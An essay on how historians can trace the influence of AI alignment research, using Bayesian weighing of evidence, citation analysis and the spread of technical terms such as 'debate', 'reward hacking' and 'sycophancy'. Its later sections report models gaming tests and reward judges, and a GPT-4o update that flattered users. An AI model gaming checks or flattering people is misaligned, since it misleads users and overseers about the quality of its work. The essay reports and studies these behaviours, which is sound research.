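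Suppose another AI lab in the invented world began running the university group's checker on every model in March 2020. A historian wants to know whether the group's published agenda led the lab to adopt the checker. Under the agenda explanation, engineers read the group's papers, began to worry that users were missing wrong answers, tried the checker, and persuaded their managers. Under the cost explanation, the lab was paying people to review answers by hand, the bill jumped in autumn 2019, and managers told the engineers to find something cheaper. The checker came from the university group in both cases, but under the cost explanation any other checker would have served the lab just as well.

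The historian finds three things. The engineers' design document cites the group's March 2016 paper. Computer logs show that an engineer ran a trial of the checker in February 2019, months before the bill jumped. The minutes of the approval meetings are complete, and nobody in them raises the problem of wrong answers getting past users.

| Evidence | Probability under the agenda explanation | Probability under the cost explanation | Likelihood ratio |
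|---|---|---|---|
| The design document cites the paper | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| The trial came before the bill jumped | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 |
| Nobody at the meetings raises wrong answers | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

The citation is weak evidence because engineers looking for a cheap tool would probably also cite the paper that described it. The early trial is close to a smoking gun, since under the cost explanation nobody yet had a reason to run one. The agenda explanation fails the hoop test posed by the minutes, but this doesn't rule it out, because an engineer who cared about wrong answers might have decided that managers would listen only to an argument about money.

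If the historian starts with even odds, the result is

1 × 1.5 × 8 × 0.25 = 3,

or 75 per cent for the agenda explanation.

A sceptic might say that few labs adopt anything because of an academic agenda and start at 10 per cent. The sceptic might also object to the 0.05, because engineers like to try out published methods and the February trial may have been one of dozens. The table shows how much these choices change the answer.

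| Prior probability of the agenda explanation | Early trial 1% probable under the cost explanation | 5% probable | 20% probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 25% | 8% |
| 25% | 83% | 50% | 20% |
| 50% | 94% | 75% | 43% |

Depending on the prior, the same three findings can therefore support a probability anywhere from 8 to 94 per cent. A historian who reports only "75 per cent" hides how much that figure depends on the prior. Fairfield and Charman suggest choosing a prior that reflects background knowledge, giving every explanation the same prior, repeating the calculation with different priors, or reporting only the likelihood ratios and letting readers supply their own priors.

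The historian can, however, investigate the probability of an early trial under the cost explanation, because the logs that record the February trial also record the lab's other trials. If engineers at this lab tried, unprompted, about one in five of the methods published in their area, the sceptic's 20 per cent is about right.

Multiplying the ratios also requires care when pieces of evidence are connected, because the probability of each piece should be conditional on the pieces already counted. Suppose the historian also finds four slide decks whose makers copied the citation from the design document. Treating all five documents as separate evidence would multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, when the slides add almost nothing to the original 1.5.

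### When the rivals can both be true

The calculation assumed that either the agenda or the cost, but not both, explains the adoption. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, argues that such mutually exclusive explanations are very rare in social science. Two explanations may instead be coincident, with each contributing to the outcome independently, or congruent, with the two interacting to produce it. Evidence for one then counts much less against the other, or not at all. Zaks reanalysed the Fashoda crisis of 1898, in which Britain and France settled rival claims on the upper Nile without fighting, and found that the same evidence could lead to new and sometimes contradictory conclusions once she allowed for these relationships.

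This also weakens the usual reading of doubly decisive tests, in which confirming one explanation eliminates the others. A signed memo reading "we are building this because of the 2016 paper" would be very unlikely if the agenda had played no part, but the review bill could still have contributed. The memo eliminates the cost explanation only if the historian has already defined that explanation as excluding any influence from the agenda.

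Fairfield and Charman respond that a researcher can always turn overlapping explanations into exclusive ones by listing the combinations. In their example, presidents promise to protect domestic industry and then break that promise, either to serve voters or to profit from the new policy. The researcher can compare five explanations, ranging from almost entirely one motive to almost entirely the other. Fairfield and Charman admit that the boundaries between these explanations are hard to define precisely.

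In the lab's case, the historian could add a joint explanation, in which an engineer persuaded by the group's papers ran the trial and managers approved the checker to save money. Under this explanation, the citation has a probability of 0.9 and the early trial 0.4, as under the agenda explanation, and the silence in the minutes has a probability of 0.8, as under the cost explanation. Fairfield and Charman say that adding an explanation means reassigning the priors and restarting the analysis, so the historian now gives each of the three explanations a prior of one third.

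| Explanation | Probability of all three findings | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.072 | 19% |
| Cost | 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.024 | 6% |
| Both | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.288 | 75% |

The agenda explanation falls from 75 to 19 per cent, although the evidence hasn't changed. The original calculation gave the best answer to the question as posed, but the question was badly framed.

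The joint explanation doesn't establish what would have happened without the agenda. When the bill jumped in autumn 2019, the engineers might have found the checker within weeks, in which case the early trial barely mattered. Or they might have had no time to test it and hired more reviewers. Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs included this question in a Bayesian method they published in 2015, which combines data on many cases with clues from within them. They sort cases into types by how each would respond to the supposed cause. A lab that would adopt the checker only if the agenda existed is a "beneficial" case, and a lab that would adopt it either way is a "destined" case.

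Fairfield and Charman find these types cumbersome for explaining a single case, because nobody can observe them and they give no information about mechanisms. That objection is fair if the question is how the lab came to its decision. But evidence about who ran the trial cannot show whether the lab was destined to adopt the checker unless it also covers the alternatives.

### Whether the numbers help

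Fairfield and Charman tested their approach on Fairfield's own research into a 2005 Chilean reform that ended a tax subsidy mainly benefiting the rich. The right-wing opposition had resisted the change for years. Fairfield argues that it stopped resisting because its presidential candidate had complained about inequality during the campaign and the president publicly challenged the opposition to support the reform. Rival explanations are that Chile's party system encourages consensus, or that the opposition's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005.

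They score evidence in decibels, where every 10 decibels multiplies the odds by ten. Officials said that the governing coalition had considered ending the subsidy in several earlier reforms and given up each time because of resistance from the right. This scored 30 decibels, or 1,000 to 1, against the party-system rival, because the party system hadn't changed in the meantime. It scored only 3 decibels, or 2 to 1, against the declining-interest rival. Interviews in which a finance ministry official and the former president credited the campaign exchange scored 10 decibels against each. Together, these two pieces of evidence improve the odds for Fairfield's explanation by a factor of 10,000 against the party-system rival and about 20 against the declining-interest rival. A single figure comparing her explanation with "anything else" would have hidden this difference.

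The full analysis covered six observations and was longer than the original article, which also contained three other case studies. Fairfield and Charman also acknowledge that there is no clear procedure for turning an interview into a probability, and they found that a day or two of intensive workshops was not enough to teach the method. Numbers add little when the evidence is overwhelming or very weak. When it is mixed, small changes to the probabilities can reverse the conclusion, as in the lab example.

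Other scholars questioned how to apply the method and whether it was worth the effort. Charman, Fairfield and Bennett (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, replied that these doubts rest on a misunderstanding of the method, including what it means for hypotheses to be mutually exclusive. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, repeats Humphreys's remark that Bayesian analysis makes judgments that researchers had to make anyway more transparent. It does, but a reader may still trust a judgment more when it is written as "75 per cent" than as "probably".

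The most convincing use of the numbers, which Fairfield and Charman also recommend, is to find out where two people disagree. An admirer of the university group and a sceptic could each fill in the table for the lab without seeing the other's figures. If they differ only on how often engineers try published methods unprompted, they can count cases. If they agree on every likelihood but differ on the prior, arguing further about the design document won't resolve their disagreement.

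### When a missing document counts

In "Silver Blaze", Holmes infers from a dog's silence in the night that the visitor to the stable was someone the dog knew. Collier classes this as a straw in the wind. The silence counts as evidence only because a dog would probably have barked at a stranger and the people nearby would probably have heard it.

A missing document needs both conditions too. Someone must have been likely to write it if the explanation is true, and the historian must have been likely to see it if they did:

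probability of finding nothing = 1 − (probability that someone wrote it × probability that the historian would see it)

In the lab example, suppose the historian looks for a memo in which an engineer recommends the checker because wrong answers are getting past users. Suppose also that such a memo is 80 per cent likely to exist under the agenda explanation and 20 per cent likely under the cost explanation. If the historian has access to every memo, finding nothing gives a ratio of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, which is substantial evidence against the agenda explanation. If the lab has released only one memo in ten, regardless of content, the ratio is 0.92 / 0.98, or about 0.94, so finding nothing is almost no evidence either way.

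But companies do not choose which documents to release at random. If the lab wants to present the checker as its own invention and never releases memos that credit outsiders, the ratio is 1 and the absence is not evidence either way. If the lab wants to look responsive to safety research and would release nine such memos in ten, the ratio is 0.28 / 0.82, or about 0.34. An absence from published documents is therefore the strongest evidence when the company had a reason to publish and a habit of doing so. A lab that has described a training step in its last five reports and omits it from the sixth may have dropped the step, or it may have decided to reveal less. The omission is evidence that it dropped the step only to the extent that the lab would be more likely to omit a dropped step than one it still uses.

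The same reasoning applies to the documents that a company does publish. Fairfield and Charman advise treating the evidence as "this source stated X" and asking how probable the statement would be under each explanation, including those under which it is false. Suppose the lab publishes a blog post thanking the university group for inspiring the checker. That might be 70 per cent likely if the agenda led to the adoption and 50 per cent likely if cost did, a ratio of only 1.4, because thanks are easy to give and make the lab look conscientious.

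Statements from people with the opposite motive are stronger evidence. Nina Tannenwald, another of Collier's examples, argues that a moral taboo helped to stop the United States from using nuclear weapons after 1945. Some of her evidence comes from officials who objected to the taboo and had little reason to invent it. The political scientist Nathaniel Beck replied that the reasons policy-makers gave cannot establish the causes of what they did, and interviews about research have the same problem. But if a manager who thought the checker a waste of money had sent an angry email complaining that the engineers had been reading too many safety papers, that would be very hard to explain unless the agenda had played some part.

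## Citations and acknowledgments as evidence of influence

Few managers write emails like that one, and few companies release them, but a historian of research nearly always has reference lists. A reference shows that an author knew of an earlier work, or at least its title, by the date of the document. If the lab's engineers cited the university group's paper in January 2019, they did not first hear of it that autumn, when the review bill jumped. But the reference doesn't show that the paper changed what they did. They might have finished their design and then looked for something to cite, or a reviewer might have asked them to add the reference.

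The value of a reference as evidence of influence depends on how often people cite work that influenced them and how often they cite work that did not. Studies have found discouraging rates for both.

### Influence that leaves no reference

M. H. MacRoberts and B. R. MacRoberts read papers for signs of earlier work and checked how much of it appeared in the bibliographies. In *Quantitative measures of communication in science* (1986), they reported that very little did. They later did the same for biogeography, the study of where species live. *Problems of citation analysis* (2010) reports that most of the influence went uncited. Authors cited some types of influential article but not others, and they made extensive use of work that hardly anyone cites. The result depends on what the reader counts as influence, and a stricter reader would find fewer omissions. The uneven pattern matters more,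 because counting more papers will not reveal a type of work that authors habitually leave out.

Work can also go uncited because it is famous. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described "obliteration by incorporation", in which a result becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source. For example, physicists who write about general relativity rarely cite Einstein's 1915 paper.

Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, measured hidden citations in physics. They applied a statistical model to the passages discussing cited work in about a million full texts, grouping phrases with the papers they accompany. They counted a phrase such as "quantum discord" as a topic's catchphrase if it pointed to that topic more than 95 per cent of the time, and a paper as foundational if it drew more than 5 per cent of the topic's citations in the data.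 A hidden citation is a paper that uses the catchphrase but cites none of the foundational papers.

Across 343 physics topics, foundational papers averaged 0.98 hidden citations for every ordinary citation. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation had 8.8. Meng and colleagues call the figures for single papers provisional, because their model works on topics rather than single papers. The figures are probably too low overall, since the strict threshold for catchphrases leaves out many topics.

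Authors who mention a topic become about 20 per cent less likely to cite its source over twenty years, and they are also less likely to cite it for the topics that people mention most. When a paper mentions a topic without citing its source (a hidden citation), about 60 per cent of the time it cites another work that does, often a review or a textbook. A historian can therefore recover many hidden citations by following references one step further. Meng and colleagues found the same pattern in computer science, even for a young topic like deep reinforcement learning.

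A missing reference becomes weaker evidence against influence as a method becomes familiar. Suppose that in 2018, when the checker is new, 90 per cent of engineers who take it from the university group cite the group's paper, and 10 per cent of those who got the idea elsewhere do too. A reference then multiplies the odds of influence by 9, and a missing one multiplies them by 0.11. By 2026 the checker is in every textbook, and the two rates are 30 and 15 per cent. A reference now only doubles the odds, and a missing one multiplies them by 0.82, which is almost no evidence.

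### References that record little or no influence

A repeated misprint can reveal that someone copied a reference. If one author gets a digit wrong in a four-digit page number, the chance that another makes the same slip independently is about one in 10,000. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used repeated misprints to estimate how many people read what they cite. They examined citations to a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. Of about 4,300 citations, 196 contained a misprint, but only 45 of the misprints were distinct, and one appeared 78 times.

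If everyone who made an original misprint had read the paper and everyone who repeated one had not, the share of readers would be 45/196, or 23 per cent. Some of the original misprints must also have come from people copying, so Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model. Each new citer finds the reference in an existing paper, reads the original with probability R or copies the reference without reading, and occasionally adds a new misprint. With N citations, T misprints and D distinct misprints,

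R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D) = (45/196) × (4,104/4,255) ≈ 0.22.

A version that drops the assumption that the process has settled down gives 0.17.

People can copy a reference and still read the paper, so copied references are weak evidence that citers did not read it. Simkin and Roychowdhury thought this was rare, because before the internet copying a reference took as much effort as typing one from the original. Reference managers have since made copying routine for careful readers too, so the method would probably underestimate how many citers read the papers they cite today. Their later review, *Theory of citing* (2011), lists other estimates of the share of copied citations, from 23 per cent to 86 per cent, but the 86 per cent estimate comes from only seven papers.

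Asking authors directly gives better evidence of influence. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, surveyed authors of papers published in 2015 about two references in each paper. The 9,380 respondents rated 17,154 references from 1 (the paper would have been very similar without the reference) to 5 (the reference motivated the whole project). Rating references this way is close to answering a counterfactual question. Respondents gave 54 per cent of the references a 1 or a 2.

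References to famous work scored higher. The estimated chance of a 4 or a 5 was 6.2 per cent for a work with a single citation, 15.6 per cent for one with 1,000 and 20.6 per cent for one with 10,000. So even a very famous work has only about a one in five chance of having had a major influence on a paper that cites it.

Authors in the survey had found about 58 per cent of their references before the project or early in it. They found the rest during the analysis, writing or peer review, and rated those as less influential. A historian with access to drafts can check when a reference first appeared, since one in the first project plan is much stronger evidence of influence than one added in the final version.

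Authors' reports of what influenced them are also biased. Teplitskiy and colleagues told randomly chosen respondents how often the reference they were rating had been cited, and low counts led them to rate its quality lower. Reputation may also affect how much influence people remember a work having.

### Citing a claim until it looks settled

Citations can also mislead when authors cite selectively. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one biomedical claim through every English-language paper on it in PubMed, the main index of medical research. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein involved in the brain damage of Alzheimer's disease, is also produced in, and injures, the muscle fibres of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. He found 242 papers that discussed the claim and 675 citations among them.

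Ten of the papers reported the relevant original data. Four of these, all from one laboratory, supported the claim and received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to original data. The other six, which weakened or refuted the claim, received the remaining 6 per cent. Two of the six came from the same laboratory as the supportive four. The laboratory never cited one of these two again, although it cited other original data on the protein 104 times.

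Papers with no data of their own then spread the claim. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of papers that each cite the next. Between 1996 and 2007 supportive citations grew sevenfold, but supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. A single review article lay on 63 per cent of all paths. Some papers also misreported the findings they cited. Three cited a study as confirming the claim when it had found no trace of the protein in three of its five patients. Others stated as fact that the protein builds up before any other damage, citing papers that had only suggested it.

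Greenberg then simulated a network in which everyone who supported the claim also acknowledged the contrary evidence. Five of the six neglected papers became as authoritative as the supportive ones. He studied only one claim, which he chose himself, so his work can't show how common the problem is, but *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the same pattern in the literature on removing tumours that have spread to the lung. Misreading alone is fairly common. *MyCites* reports a check of 306 ecology citations in which 7.2 per cent of the cited articles did not support the statement at all.

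Citations also spread stories about where a technique came from. If thirty papers state that a training method grew out of alignment research, a historian should check whether they rely on thirty separate sources or on one blog post. If they all rely on the post, they add almost no evidence to it, just as the four copied slide decks in the lab example added almost nothing to the design document.

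### Weighing citations instead of counting them

Researchers have tried several ways to learn more from citations than a count shows. One is to classify each citation by purpose. *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* provides a machine-readable vocabulary that lets authors label a citation as, for example, using a method or disputing a result. Most authors don't do this, so researchers train programs to classify citations. Marco Valenzuela, Vu Ha and Oren Etzioni (2015) had annotators mark about 450 citations as important or incidental. Their program found 90 per cent of the important ones, and the annotators had marked as important 65 per cent of the citations it picked out. The annotators were not the citing authors, so these figures measure agreement with a careful reader. Xiaodan Zhu and colleagues (2015) asked authors to name their most influential references, and found that the best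 predictor was how many times the text mentions a reference, which a historian can count by hand.

Norman Hummon and Patrick Doreian introduced main-path analysis in 1989, in a study of the research behind DNA's structure, as a way to find the route by which a field developed. The method counts how many citation paths pass through each link in a network and follows the busiest links from the earliest papers to the latest. Greenberg's network is a reason for caution, because its busiest route ran through a review with no data.

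The disruption index measures whether a work replaced what came before it. Let i be the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite only its references. Then

disruption = (i − j) / (i + j + k).

If 60 later papers cite the university group's paper alone, 20 cite it along with its sources, and 40 cite only the sources, the index is (60 − 20)/120, or 0.33. An index near 1 means the field treats the paper as a new starting point. Tests of the index have mostly compared it with experts' opinions of papers, not with authors' accounts of what influenced them. The index also misses hidden citations, because an engineer who learned about the checker from a textbook and cites only the textbook isn't in any of the three counts.

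### What acknowledgments add

Acknowledgments record people, funding and help that never appear in a reference list. Simkin and Roychowdhury thank J. M. Kosterlitz for correspondence, which shows that they were in touch with him, as a citation of his paper could not. They were counting misprints in other papers' citations of that paper. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on alignment, names the Australian AI Safety Institute as a collaborator and an Australian government department as its funder.

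Thanking someone in a paper is easy, and a named funder may have paid a student's salary without caring about the topic. But an acknowledgment can lead a historian to better documents. If a university group thanked an engineer at a lab for comments on a draft in 2015, the historian knows whose correspondence to ask for. A grant number leads to a proposal written before the work was done, which a historian needs to tell whether the money started a project or paid for one already under way. Proposals also need careful reading, because Greenberg obtained some under freedom of information law and found the same selective citing as in published papers, sometimes used to justify the request for money.

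### What is different about alignment

Alignment researchers often publish ideas on forums and blogs before they write papers, or instead of writing them. Papers can cite these posts, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* does with one from the AI Alignment Forum, but a citation database that covers only journals and conferences will miss much of this exchange. Some influential documents never became public. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, mentions a long one that Dario Amodei wrote around 2018 to argue that AI would advance mainly through more computing power. Nobody outside his circle could have cited it.

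Selective publishing by AI companies leaves gaps in the evidence from reference lists, as missing memos do in other records, because a lab that uses an outside idea in a secret training method will not cite it. Patents fill some of these gaps, but AI training methods often stay trade secrets.

Language models have also begun to invent references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses a scan in which the detection company GPTZero found 100 invented references in 53 of 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. All 53 had passed peer review. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the latest conference. At a computing-education conference, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026,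 according to *Testing Our Foundations* (2026).

Invented references are a small share of all references, and they add nothing to any real paper's citation count. They matter because they show that an author cited work without opening it. An author who lets a language model fill in references will mostly get real ones, and no detector can tell that the author never opened those either. For recent papers, a citation is therefore no longer reliable evidence even that the author knew of the work.

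### The record of "AI safety via debate"

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, published "AI safety via debate". They proposed training two AI systems to argue before a human judge, hoping that each would expose the other's errors and help the judge assess answers that no human could check alone. They supported the proposal with a result from complexity theory, which *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) summarises. If the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the problem's size, a judge who checks only simple steps can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way. Many of these problems appear to be far too hard for the judge to solve directly.

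Eight years later, researchers still cite the proposal for its substance. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* questions whether the proposal's original motivation was enough and argues that theory should focus on what a model can learn. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) designs a new protocol with stronger guarantees. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges but had mixed results with weaker language models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate helped the judge in three of five pairings of models. Most of these citations would rate a 4 or a 5 on Teplitskiy's scale.

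The citations are less independent than they look. Irving and Jonah Brown-Cohen co-wrote at least three of the later theoretical papers with other colleagues, and Brown-Cohen is also an author of the main experiment at a lab. Part of the record therefore shows a group of researchers continuing an agenda rather than outsiders adopting it.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model about the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller, fixed model judging its answers. In ordinary training of this kind, the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its score rises while its answers get worse. The researchers had the same model also act as a critic, which earned reward when the judge rejected the answer. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 74.7 per cent with the critic and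 72.6 per cent without it, compared with 77.3 per cent when training used the correct answers instead of a judge. The judge also stayed accurate for much longer with the critic. The researchers had to limit how much the critic could write, because in early trials it won nearly every time by writing more.

Kenton and colleagues cite the proposal as the source of the game they trained on, which is good evidence that it got from a paper to an experiment inside a major lab, but not that it was used in a product. They describe their results as encouraging for the feasibility of debate and, to their knowledge, the first to show that training this way reduces the exploitation of a judge in this kind of setting. They would be less likely to write that if Google already trained its released models by debate. This is little evidence about other companies, whose training methods are mostly secret. *What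 just happened?* claims that researchers justified RLHF as a first step towards methods such as debate, and that the next step essentially never came. Its author is openly critical of the labs, but the claim fits the public record, which contains eight years of papers and experiments and no documented use of debate as a routine training step.

If a lab announces that a critic model helps to train its products, that won't settle whether the 2018 proposal deserves the credit. Elasky and colleagues found that one independent critique gave nearly all of debate's benefit, and that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Kenton and colleagues' main result also used a single critique. Models can also write useful critiques without any debate, as William Saunders and colleagues showed for summaries in 2022. A historian would have to look for a feature more specific to debate, such as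 a critic that earns reward only at the expense of the model it criticises, and then ask where the lab's engineers got it.

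## The spread of technical terms as evidence of influence

An engineer who uses an idea without citing its source may still use the source's terms. To test for influence, a historian finds a term's earliest use, plots its later uses by date and group, and checks whether each new user learned it through the people who coined it. Most of the effort goes into the last step, because a graph of the term's frequency looks much the same whether people learned it from the research agenda's papers or from a newspaper.

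A shared word is strong evidence of influence only if people outside the agenda would rarely have used it. Suppose the university group in the invented timeline calls its written objections "dissent lines". An engineer who got the idea from the group might use that phrase half the time, and one who had never heard of the group perhaps one time in a hundred. Finding the phrase in a design document therefore multiplies the odds of influence by 50. The word "objection" might appear 80 per cent of the time in the first case and 50 per cent in the second, so finding it multiplies the odds by only 1.6.

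### Phrases inherited along citation links

Kuhn, Perc and Helbing (2014), in *Inheritance patterns in citation networks reveal scientific memes*, found a way to score every phrase in a literature at once. They treat a phrase as something that a paper can inherit from the papers it cites. For each phrase, they divide all papers into those that cite at least one paper containing the phrase and those that cite none. The "sticking factor" is the share of the first group that contains the phrase, and the "sparking factor" is the share of the second group that does. Then

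propagation score = sticking factor / sparking factor

meme score = share of all papers containing the phrase × propagation score.

If 100 papers in a database of 1,000 cite a paper containing "dissent lines", and 30 of them use the phrase, the sticking factor is 0.30. If 9 of the other 900 use it, the sparking factor is 0.01 and the propagation score is 0.30 / 0.01, or 30. The meme score is the phrase's frequency across all the papers, 0.039, multiplied by 30, or about 1.2. Very rare phrases could score highly by chance, so Kuhn and colleagues add a few fictitious papers to the counts, which would lower the propagation score here to about 22. Words like "the" have a propagation score of about 1 because they are just as common in papers that could not have inherited them.

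Kuhn and colleagues applied the score to 47 million publication records. In physics, the top phrases were "loop quantum cosmology", "unparticle" and "sonoluminescence". Two doctoral students with physics degrees agreed that 81 per cent of the 150 top-scoring phrases were important physics concepts, compared with 25 per cent of randomly chosen phrases. When Kuhn and colleagues shuffled the texts among papers of about the same date but kept the citation links, the number of phrases with any score fell from about 1.4 million to 89,356, so the pattern isn't merely the result of everyone using fashionable words at the same time.

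The score still doesn't show that authors learned a phrase from the papers they cite. Someone who already works on sonoluminescence will use the word and cite other papers about it. The score also counts only exact strings of text, so it doesn't treat an engineer's variant such as "dissenting lines" as inherited. For a historian, the most useful output may be the list of papers that use a phrase without citing any earlier user, since the phrase in each was either coined independently or borrowed without citation. Rare phrases are better clues here too. *Big Missing Data* (2017) reports, as Kuhn and colleagues did, that less frequent phrases spread more along citation links.

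### Changes in the language of a field

Gerow, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring discursive influence across scholarship*, measured influence without requiring a citation link. Their model sorts the words of a collection into topics, groups of words that tend to occur together, and lets the mix of words in each topic change over time. A paper scores highly if later papers on its topics move towards its wording. They also simulated the removal of single papers by subtracting a paper's estimated contribution from a topic and measuring how much the topic changed. This is the smallest deletion possible, since it does not account for what other people would have written instead.

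Their measure agreed only loosely with citation counts, with a correlation of 0.32 in physics. For example, Philip Wallace's 1947 paper on the structure of graphite received few citations until 2004, when physicists isolated graphene and citations spiked, but its estimated contribution to the language of materials research had already jumped in 2001. Citations to a paper generally faded faster than its effect on later wording, as expected from obliteration by incorporation.

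Other papers had many citations but little effect on language. A 1939 paper on how to mark turtles for future identification, which zoologists and ecologists still cite, altered only 9 of the 53 topics in the collection. The most cited paper in computational linguistics, which introduced the Penn Treebank, also scored low, though that resource sped up research on parsing. An alignment agenda whose main product was a dataset or a test could therefore look unimportant on this measure even if every lab used that product.

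The model also takes account of who wrote a paper and where it appeared. An economics paper from 1976 scored near the top partly because it had an eminent author and appeared in a leading journal. Including these details helps to predict citations, but it makes the scores unsuitable for testing whether an obscure group influenced a famous one. The scores also depend on how many topics the researcher chooses. The *Supporting Information for Measuring Discursive Influence Across Scholarship* reports a correlation of only 0.26 between scores from models with one topic and 100 topics, and 0.54 between those with 50 and 100. James Evans, one of the model's developers, told the University of Chicago that it could be used on any writing, even writing without anything like citations. Forum posts on alignment would be an obvious candidate, but because the rankings change so much with one setting,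 researchers could use them only as a starting point and would still need to read the posts.

New meanings of existing words can also spread. In *Follow the Leader*, Soni, Lerman and Eisenstein (2019) trained one model of word meanings on the oldest 500,000 of 2.4 million computer science abstracts and another on the newest 500,000. For the 1,000 words whose meanings had changed most, they checked which model better predicted the words around each use. An abstract counts as ahead of its time if it fits the newer model better than other abstracts from the same year do. Those abstracts received more citations, even after the researchers controlled for content and other factors. But an author can adopt a new meaning early without influencing how others use the word.

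Soni, Bamman and Eisenstein (2022), in *Predicting Long-Term Citations from Short-Term Linguistic Influence*, tried to estimate the teaching as well. In 36,645 computational linguistics papers they found 2,910 changes of meaning. One was "attention", which around 2015 shifted from its everyday sense to a technical one in neural networks. They then assumed that each use of a word in its new sense makes later uses more likely:

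expected uses in a year = the word's base rate + the sum, over earlier uses, of (influence of the paper × a factor that shrinks with time).

Fitting this model to all the words together gives each paper a single influence score. Among papers published in 2012, those in the top tenth received 14.5 per cent more long-term citations than comparable papers in the bottom half. This suggests that the scores measure something real, but citations are themselves a poor guide to influence. The method also can't show who influenced whom, because estimating a separate influence for every pair among thousands of papers would be too difficult. A historian still has to read dated documents to find out where a particular lab got a particular word.

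### "Reward hacking"

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Researchers knew about the problem long before the phrase became common. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an evolutionary program that was supposed to produce an oscillator and instead produced a radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed agents that could tamper with their own inputs, a problem that others called "wireheading".

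In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* named one of its five problems "reward hacking." That December, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei at OpenAI published an example that many people still cite, a boat in a racing game that circled a lagoon hitting targets instead of finishing the course. Researchers at DeepMind used competing terms, "reward gaming" in 2017 and "specification gaming" for the list of examples that Victoria Krakovna began publishing in 2018.

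The phrase "reward hacking" entered system cards once companies were training models heavily on programming tasks. In the February 2025 card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the AI company Anthropic reported that the model sometimes wrote code that passed the tests without solving the general problem, and attributed this to reward hacking during training. Its May 2025 card for the Claude 4 models included a section on the subject, with results from tests in which some tasks were designed to be impossible. By 2026, Kenton and colleagues could use the phrase in the title of their Google DeepMind paper on debate without needing to explain its origin.

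The 2016 paper and Anthropic's cards are closely connected. Amodei, the paper's first author, runs Anthropic, and Chris Olah, another author, co-founded it. The wording is therefore good evidence that the staff who wrote the cards belonged to the tradition that popularised the term. It is much weaker evidence that the agenda led to Anthropic's tests, because a company that sells a programming assistant will soon notice when the assistant cheats on programming tests, whatever the staff call the behaviour.

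The 2016 paper suggested deliberately planting weaknesses and watching whether an agent exploited them, which resembles giving a model an impossible task. But any engineer who suspected cheating might have thought of the same check. Unless a document connects the two tests, the best reading is that the phrase spread without the method and named a problem the labs would have found anyway.

### "Sycophancy"

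"Sycophancy" has long been an ordinary English word, so its appearance in a company's documents is weaker evidence of influence than "reward hacking" would be. Its use in alignment owes much to Ajeya Cotra, whose 2021 essay divided possible future models into saints, sycophants and schemers. Her sycophants pursue people's short-term approval, even when that is bad for them.

In late 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a way to measure "sycophancy" in language models. They gave models a description of a user with particular opinions, asked a question, and counted how often the answer matched the user's view. On questions about philosophy and language-processing research, their largest models matched it more than 90 per cent of the time. In 2023 Google researchers published a training method that reduced the behaviour. The same year, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed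 that people rating answers sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. Among these researchers, the term spread together with a method for measuring the behaviour.

In rules for model behaviour published in February 2025, OpenAI instructed its models not to be sycophantic, but its checks before releasing an update to GPT-4o that April included no specific test for sycophancy. The update, released on 25 April to what was then the main model in ChatGPT, flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. In an account published on 2 May, the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

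OpenAI promised to add such tests, and in August 2025 it reported sycophancy results in the system card for GPT-5. The timing suggests that public embarrassment was a more likely cause than research. Published tests had existed for more than two years, but OpenAI added one to its process only after users complained, many of whom called the behaviour "glazing". The research may still have made the test quicker to build, and a historian could check for this by seeing whether OpenAI reused the design of Perez's questions.

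### Words without the work, and work without the word

People sometimes attach a new term to work that was already under way. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo recalls John Schulman giving reasons to think of WebGPT, a system that let OpenAI's models browse the web, as an alignment project, roughly because models that can look things up will be more honest. If OpenAI would have built WebGPT anyway, the "alignment" label is weak evidence of why it was built. But Ngo thinks the label itself helped persuade several researchers who cared about alignment to join the project.

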